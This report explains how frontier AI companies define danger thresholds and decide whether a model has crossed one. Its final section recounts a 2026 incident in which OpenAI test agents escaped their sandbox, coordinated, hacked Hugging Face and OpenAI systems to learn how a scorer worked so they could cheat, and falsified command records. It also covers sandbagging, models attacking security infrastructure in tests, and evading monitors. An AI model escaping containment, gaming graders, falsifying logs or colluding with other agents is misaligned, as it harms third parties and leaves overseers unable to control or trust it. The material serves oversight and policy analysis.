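# Claims that AI models have passed their makers' own danger thresholds

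## How AI companies define a red line and decide that a model has crossed it

In July 2026, several AI safety experts claimed that models built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, appeared to have passed a danger threshold that OpenAI had set (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had promised in writing to halt development of any model that reached the threshold until it had specified adequate protections.

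Many of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have published a safety framework, a policy that links certain dangerous capabilities to the protections the company will put in place once a model has them. Claims that a model has passed its maker's danger threshold are about these policies. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. Journalists and campaigners prefer the term "red line" for the description of a capability and what the company promised to do about it.

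### The parts of a safety framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each area, OpenAI starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools that existed around 2021.

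OpenAI derives capability thresholds from the threat model. Each threshold is a written description of an ability that triggers duties for the company once a model has it. There are two levels, High and Critical. A model at High would significantly increase an existing danger, while a model at Critical would open a route to severe harm that has no real precedent. The experts quoted in July 2026 meant the Critical level for cyberattacks, which is, roughly, the ability to defeat well-defended systems without human guidance.

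At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Safeguards are measures that limit the harm from a capability without necessarily removing it. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, restricting who gets access, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Some safeguards protect against people who misuse the model, and others against a misaligned model, which is one that does harm against its makers' intentions.

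If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Press accounts often shorten this to "a pause", but the commitment is narrower because OpenAI writes the condition for ending the halt. The 2025 framework details security practices and example safeguards for High only. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, after it had determined that an upcoming model might already be at Critical.

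OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge this publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anyone claiming that OpenAI broke its commitment therefore has to check whether it had already publicly acknowledged such a change.

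The Preparedness Framework is a voluntary commitment, though laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to have a framework of this kind. To meet those laws, OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sorts risks into numbered tiers. Some of the tier descriptions repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, but the document counts much smaller harms, including a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident.

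### One decision, from the tests to the board

Before OpenAI releases a new frontier model, staff first run automated capability evaluations, or tests of what the model can do, under the company's Preparedness Framework. They decide in advance which scores would indicate that the model may have crossed a threshold. The tests measure proxies because directly testing whether the model helps someone build a weapon would require building one. For biological weapons, for example, some of the questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work.

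The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, telling The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff within existing teams now hold these responsibilities, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The dispute is over whether that amounts to disbanding the team.

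The results go into a Capabilities Report, which staff submit to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which is slower and more expensive work such as attempts by human experts to draw out the capability, laboratory studies, or tests by an outside evaluator.

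No test score automatically determines whether a model has crossed a red line. OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment". Part of the reason, according to its Frontier Governance Framework, is that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. For example, a model that cannot answer exam questions about growing a virus is unlikely to coach a novice through the work, but one that answers them all correctly might still fail to get the novice through the lab work.

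A conclusion that a model has not crossed a red line can also be wrong. A model's performance depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into tools, prompts and computing power to bring out its best performance, and somebody may later find a better method. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Because of these two limits, there is a wide range of results for which nobody can say with confidence which side of the line a model is on.

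If the group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, it reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes how the harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, more testing of the safeguards, or stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership can also act without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review decisions and demand reports. In this procedure,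 only the board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

No outsider has a formal part in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The advisory group "may opt" to seek independent opinions, and OpenAI commits to arranging outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and such testing is available and feasible. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from within. This arrangement gives them closer access to evidence, but no vote on whether a model is over a threshold.

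The public mostly learns the outcome from the system card, the report that OpenAI publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI may redact or summarise what it discloses, so an outside expert who calls a model Critical is applying the framework's published wording to whatever evidence is public. The expert may well be right, and may reach that conclusion before the company does, but the expert's statement is not a determination under the framework.

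### Four meanings of "crossed"

A headline that a model has crossed a red line may mean that the model has the dangerous capability the line describes, that the company cannot rule this out, that the company is treating the model as if it had the capability, or that the company broke its promise about what it would do if a model crossed the line. People often confuse these claims, and each needs different evidence.

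A model either has a capability or lacks it, whether or not anyone has run the right test. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, after the model had, among other things, found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into a working attack.

Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, had concluded only that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in the same model. Preliminary results were too strong for OpenAI to clear the model but not yet enough for it to declare that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI says it reached the stronger conclusion by gathering more evidence and running more tests.

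A company makes a precautionary designation when it decides to treat a model as over the threshold because it cannot rule the capability out, without having shown that the model has it. OpenAI acknowledges having done this "out of an abundance of caution", without direct evidence that a model had reached the new level. The practice is reasonable because proof may take months to assemble, and a company that waits for it leaves the model without the safeguards in the meantime. This practice led OpenAI in August to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, more than three weeks before it declared the model Critical.

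A precautionary designation is good evidence that the company's tests could no longer rule out the capability the threshold describes, but much weaker evidence that the model has that capability. The absence of a designation does not show that a model is below the threshold, since the company may not have finished testing or may have tested badly.

Showing that a company broke a promise means comparing what it did with what it had written. The model's abilities matter only because they trigger the commitment. The two sides can therefore agree on a model's rating and still disagree about whether the company broke its promise. In February 2026, critics alleged that OpenAI had omitted required safeguards for a model it rated High in cybersecurity. According to Nolan, the company answered that its framework did not require those safeguards in that case.

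A model can reach a danger threshold without its maker breaking a promise. In an invented example, a company named Northfield has promised that once one of its models can break into a well-defended bank without human help, it will keep the model on isolated computers and not sell access until hired testers have spent a month failing to get past its safeguards. In March, a new model breaks into a replica of a bank's network. Northfield moves the model to isolated machines that day and postpones the launch. The testers get past the safeguards in April, Northfield fixes the weakness, and the testers then fail for all of May. Northfield launches the model in June, which its promise allows even though the model still has the capability.

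A company can also break its promise without its model crossing a red line. If Northfield had promised to test every model before launch and then skipped the tests, it would have broken its promise even if the model turned out to be very bad at hacking.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, by itself or for a user, regardless of what it tends to do. For example, a model that can steal money from a bank has crossed a threshold for that ability even if it never tries. Repeated attempts that always fail do not put a model over the threshold.

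A model can be rated at a higher danger threshold than another and still behave better. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its agents had been running, and watched whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that it rated only High, attempted this in 56% of the tests when it ran without production safeguards. Astra, which is more capable and rated Critical, never did. The result is modest evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere, because it comes from the company's own simulation and a model that recognised the test would also have scored zero.

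Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI considers a model's tendencies mainly at a later stage, when judging its safeguards. The company may argue that a model is safe to release partly because it reliably follows instructions and shows few signs of deception. Bad behaviour counts against that argument. It can also be evidence of capability, because it shows what the model was able to do under those conditions, whereas good behaviour doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, since it may have abilities it does not use. OpenAI separately studies "sandbagging", its term for a model performing differently in tests than in real conditions. It considers a model's tendency to sandbag as well as its ability to do so, but has set no High or Critical level for sandbagging.

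Companies run these tests with safeguards reduced because they are trying to measure a model's ability. If a model refuses to write an attack, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have written one, and a determined attacker would try to get around the refusal, perhaps with a cleverly worded prompt. OpenAI therefore aims to test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using its most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps). If the company intends to release a model's weights, the tests should also account for attackers who retrain it.

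When a company tests a model with reduced safeguards, the result estimates what a capable adversary could extract from it. Ordinary customers will usually get a more restricted product. Reducing safeguards also makes the testing more dangerous. The models that attacked Hugging Face were operating with reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks", according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

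### How common the frameworks are

The broadest comparison of AI companies' safety policies is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025, updated that December), published by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it is not neutral about their value, but its comparison quotes the companies' own texts at length. It lists twelve companies with a published policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had committed to publishing one, and four more joined later.

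| Element of the policy | Companies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight, internal or external | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
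| Intention to elicit a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The elements common to all the companies' policies are the least binding. METR counts three of the twelve companies, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, as having no capability thresholds, so nobody could accuse their models of crossing one. Amazon and xAI have thresholds but no conditions for halting development. A critic who says that a company "should have stopped" first needs to check whether the company had committed to stopping.

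Companies also use the word "critical" differently, so two models given that label by their makers may have little in common. OpenAI uses it for the higher of two levels. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and Microsoft grades risk in four steps from low to critical. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the risk "cannot be mitigated", so whether it has to stop depends partly on its view of its own safeguards.

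Companies also revise their policies. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and for release. Anyone claiming that a model has crossed a line therefore has to specify which version of the policy they are using.

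## Which dangerous capabilities the red lines cover

Most red lines describe one of three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or automating the research that improves AI. METR calls these the most common threat models in the companies' policies. Of the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025, eleven covered chemical or biological weapons and ten covered cyberattacks, but only six covered AI research. Meta and xAI had no line for AI research.

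Several companies have revised their policies since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions in 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's web page for the policy (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI still used its April 2025 thresholds when it rated Astra Critical in September 2026. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its newer safety practices.

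### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, would meet that definition. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which US officials estimated to have cost about $10 billion, would not, although it would pass the $1 billion mark in OpenAI's companion document for regulators. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms.

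OpenAI gives a capability its own thresholds only if the risk it creates meets five conditions. The risk must be severe and new, there must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that track the capability. The harm must also either be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", but gives no general figure for how severe they must be. Its upper threshold on weapons is meant to cover events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic.

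### Biological and chemical weapons

The main worry is that AI could replace the expertise that has so far kept most people from making these weapons. At OpenAI's High level, a model gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could have done without the model. For that comparison, OpenAI assumes they would have had unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the one before it, every model might add only a little help and none would reach the High level.

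Anthropic's lower threshold similarly applies to models that can significantly help people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

The upper thresholds differ more. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control ranks as most dangerous, such as anthrax and smallpox. It also reaches that level if it can complete the whole production process for a biological threat without human intervention, once someone connects it to tools and equipment. OpenAI associates this level with millions of deaths.

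Anthropic's upper threshold covers only new weapons. A model reaches it if it can substitute for a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. The imagined user is a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes. With the model, this team could design and deploy a new weapon without having to recruit one of those specialists. Anthropic revised the threshold in May to follow the threat more closely, according to its changelog (2026). Under its 2025 policy, the test was whether a model would substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

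If a model could run a robotic laboratory and produce a known pathogen from start to finish, OpenAI would have to rate it Critical. Under Anthropic's policy, it would reach only the lower threshold, because the weapon isn't new. Microsoft's highest rating, also called critical, applies to a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon, according to the text METR quotes. OpenAI would rate that ability High.

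Companies test for these abilities with both written questions and practical exercises. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and check whether a model can work with outside tools, for instance to order materials online. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it ran uplift trials, which compare how well novices do with and without a model. Uplift trials come much closer than exam questions to measuring what the threshold describes, but they need many participants and take far longer.

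The policies are less consistent about nuclear weapons. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities in 2025 and made them a subject for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while its current ones cover only chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon covered all four in the policies METR compared.

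### Cyberattacks

At the High level, OpenAI worries that automation will increase the number of attacks faster than defenders can adapt. A model reaches this level if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale operations, for example by carrying out attacks from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets" (computer systems that have been deliberately and competently defended). A model reaches the Critical level if it can, by itself, find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker, for which no fix exists) in many such systems, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on them from a general instruction. OpenAI fears that one person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

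A model that is good at hacking could also break out of its test environment or disable the monitoring around it, and OpenAI would then have trouble tracking any other risk the model posed. For this reason, OpenAI requires protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, but not of one rated High only in weapons or AI research. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes this difference and raises the concern that if OpenAI set the cyber threshold too high, the protections against misalignment would also come too late.

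Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy currently has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company assesses that risk in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's law on frontier AI. The framework sorts hacking capabilities into tiers. Someone who says that a Claude model has crossed Anthropic's red line for hacking must therefore mean one of those tiers.

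Testers give models hacking puzzles, ask them to find flaws in real software, and have them attack simulated company networks. These tests are more direct than the biological ones because a tester can safely check whether an attack works. Choosing the targets is hard, because results from an undefended simulated network are weak evidence of how the model would do against a bank's security team.

### AI that does AI research

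Automated AI research is dangerous mainly because of what it could lead to. If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, new capabilities in hacking or biology might appear faster than a company could test for them. OpenAI also mentions the risk that humans could lose control of the system.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it raises productivity over 2024 levels as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a sustained speed-up, in which the company spends several months making a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024.

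Anthropic has one threshold. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective scale of training then grows ninefold (3 × 3) in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. Progress has doubled in speed if that 81-fold growth takes only one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice as much research may produce less than twice as much progress.

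By this measure, Anthropic's threshold is much lower than OpenAI's Critical level. A company crosses Anthropic's threshold if AI doubles its progress, while OpenAI's sign of acceleration is a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the speed-up must last for months before anyone can confirm it. Anthropic can declare its threshold crossed before it observes a doubling, if it expects one.

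Tests can measure how well a model does an engineer's job, but not how much faster a whole company is progressing. That requires measuring progress across several generations of models and estimating how much of it came from AI rather than from more staff or computing power. Only the company has most of the records needed.

### The thresholds side by side

The table shortens the wording of five companies' thresholds. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI it follows the 2025 policies that METR compared.

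| Policy | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention | High: automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: exploits zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | High: equivalent to a strong engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research |
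| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds. Upper: substitutes for world-leading specialists in making new weapons | No threshold in this policy | Replaces the whole research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles in speed |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Speeds up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, or automates the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost |
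| Meta (2025) | Critical: would "uniquely enable" a listed scenario, from known weapons made by low-skilled people to new agents made by experts | Critical: would uniquely enable a listed scenario, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company | None |
| xAI (2025) | The system answers 1 in 20 or more restricted queries | Same limit | None |

xAI's threshold is the odd one out because it measures how the finished product behaves. A model that knew how to build a weapon but nearly always refused to explain it would stay within xAI's limit, whereas OpenAI would rate it by what it could do without the refusals. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, rely more on numerical benchmarks than most. A number is easier for outsiders to check, but in xAI's case it describes the safeguards and says little about the underlying ability.

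Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching one of its Critical Capability Levels. It sets alert thresholds below each level, so an alert means the model may be close and needs a fuller assessment. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies protections before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1 added further lines, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both kinds of level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a headline about Google's "capability levels" is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind.

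The companies also attach different consequences to their red lines. OpenAI has promised to halt development at its Critical level. Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. For new biological weapons, for example, it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, but it only recommends the stronger security that would stop well-resourced thieves. A Claude model could therefore cross this threshold without Anthropic being obliged to pause.

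### Manipulation, deception and escape from control

Fewer policies cover AI that manipulates people, deceives its developers or operates beyond their control. In METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation as a separate risk. Google DeepMind also covered misalignment, Naver and xAI covered loss of control, and Magic covered models that copy themselves and adapt without human help.

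OpenAI puts several of these abilities into its Research Categories. One is autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources while committing crimes that add up to severe harm. Another is undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people in charge or planting weaknesses in security code. OpenAI studies these abilities and considers some of them when it judges its protections, but it has set no High or Critical level for them. OpenAI's companion document for regulators does describe tiers for loss of control. At the third and highest tier, a model would be so stealthy that monitoring could no longer reliably detect an attempt to evade human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

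Anthropic has a full threshold in this area, which applies when an AI system has some capacity for independent action and subterfuge, people rely on it heavily, and it has extensive access to sensitive assets. The fear is that such a system could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mostly inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. Because the threshold depends partly on how people use a model, a company could cross it without building a new one, by giving an existing model more access.

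In 2025, xAI set a numerical limit for deception. Its models had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. This limit is very permissive. MASK also measures what a model tends to do, so a model capable of skilled deception could pass by being honest during the test.

Google DeepMind merged its misalignment and AI research domains in version 3.1 of its safety framework, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis. Treating them together makes sense because a model that does much of a company's research also has the most opportunities to sabotage it.

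### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework had thresholds for persuasion, which OpenAI removed in April 2025. It said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for inclusion, which focus on severe harm as OpenAI defines it, and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

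In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but said this did not relieve OpenAI of its own responsibility. He also quoted the old Critical threshold, which a model would reach if its content were "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests.

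The old wording supports Mowshowitz. A model with that power could presumably talk the staff of a power station or a weapons laboratory into helping it, and the result could easily count as severe under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's reasoning is more convincing for weaker forms of persuasion, such as a chatbot that shifts some voters' opinions, because that kind of harm is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. But OpenAI could have kept only the extreme threshold, or made persuasion a Research Category, as it did with nuclear weapons.

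OpenAI went back to listing manipulation as a risk in May 2026, when its companion document for regulators included it, with election interference as an example. The document suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, and it sets no tiers for manipulation, so there is no threshold that a model could cross.

### Words that leave room for judgement

Careful readers can disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has crossed a line, because much of the thresholds' wording has no fixed meaning. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI doesn't say how many systems are enough or how it would choose them. When OpenAI paraphrased the threshold in September 2026, it kept "many" and changed "hardened" to "well-protected". It also replaced "without human intervention" with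 "without a person guiding each step", which seems to allow some human help.

The High level refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so part of the difference between High and Critical is the word "reasonably". One expert might consider a company network with up-to-date software and a small security team reasonably hardened, while another might consider it hardened. The two could then disagree about whether OpenAI had to halt development.

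The phrase "significantly help" in Anthropic's lower weapons threshold is also ambiguous. If 1% of novices in a trial completed a dangerous laboratory task without a model and 3% completed it with one, the model would have tripled the success rate, but 97% would still fail. The policy doesn't specify whether the relative increase or the final success rate matters more.

Putting numbers in a threshold makes it less ambiguous, but some ambiguity can remain. Anthropic's AI research threshold originally referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant faster progress.

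The companies defend loose wording by saying that nobody knows enough yet to be precise. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Microsoft says that descriptions in words give it flexibility while the science is young. This is a fair defence, since a precise line in the wrong place could be worse than a vague one, but loose wording leaves the interpretation to the company, which has a commercial interest in the answer. The independent analysis of Google DeepMind's version 3.1 welcomes the new tracked levels but likewise finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

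### Red lines defined by outcomes

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. Its red lines are harmful outcomes that the two organisations consider unacceptable, in areas that include cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Its yellow lines are early-warning indicators that a developer should strengthen its safeguards before a model gets close to a red line.

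The two lines create three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone they need stronger protections and tighter control over who uses the model, and in the red zone they should suspend development, deployment or both.

An outcome depends on more than the model's ability, so the framework also considers where the model is running and who might cause the harm. The same model might be in the yellow zone on a sealed research computer and in the red zone as a public service. OpenAI would give it the same capability rating in both places and consider the setting when judging its safeguards. The Chinese approach comes closer to what people fear, but it makes it harder to prove that a model has crossed a red line, because whoever makes the claim has to show a realistic path to the harm as well as the ability.

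Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested models from several developers against these lines in 2025. It found none in the red zone but placed most in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, a capability OpenAI had dropped from its own framework three months earlier.

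## July 2026: did the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face reach the Critical level?

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model receives a program with a known flaw and has to write a working attack that exploits it. Starting on July 7, 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a command line.

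The attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and of a research model that OpenAI has not named and says it never intended to release. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the research model "even more capable" than Sol. Both ran without the filters that block hacking requests in OpenAI's products. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model and about 5% were copies of Sol.

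OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. Starting on July 8, some of them got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's network, and about 1,200 began exchanging messages. On July 10, one found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. On July 11, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, and they kept extending their access until the company locked them out on July 13. About 700 agents took part.

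Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. A security alert on July 19 led it to realize this on July 20, and it disclosed its role on July 21.

According to OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. The damage was limited, since Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

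Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Another internal model, from the same family as Astra, took part in a separate test run that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says Astra itself was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

### The claim and OpenAI's reply

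On July 25, Nolan reported in Fortune that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said "it looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria" and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project (Fortune spells his name Johnson), thought a "plain reading" of the threshold supported the claim, pointing out that the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-days. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if this attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked.

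All three hedged. They were relying on OpenAI's four-day-old statement and had no access to the agents' logs. Calvin was also talking about the research model, and the evidence about it is very different from the evidence about Sol.

OpenAI did not say whether it agreed. Its spokesperson sent Nolan a statement calling the incident unprecedented and promising a technical report after a thorough review. Fortune (2026) had printed the same words a day earlier, in an article about AI executives who wanted more details, so OpenAI had not written them to answer the question about the threshold. That article also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident at a round table on July 23.

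On July 28, OpenAI added that after its review, it would take the matter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the Safety Advisory Group "under our Preparedness Framework". A month later, it published a summary of the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which does not report a decision from either group.

### What METR and Redwood looked at

OpenAI wrote the technical report itself, but hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published the results of an outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

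They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files agents had sent each other. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they saw dated from July 7 or later. This left out earlier incidents during training and the later break-in at OpenAI. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

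The investigators found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. The agents already knew how to get the right answers by cheating, but their reasoning indicated that they expected the scorer to catch them. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had got its answer. Of 533 agents active in the group before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, even though agents had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

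METR acknowledges weaknesses in its work. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, analyse most of it. Those copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Agents had falsified records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in falsification but could not rule out better-hidden ones.

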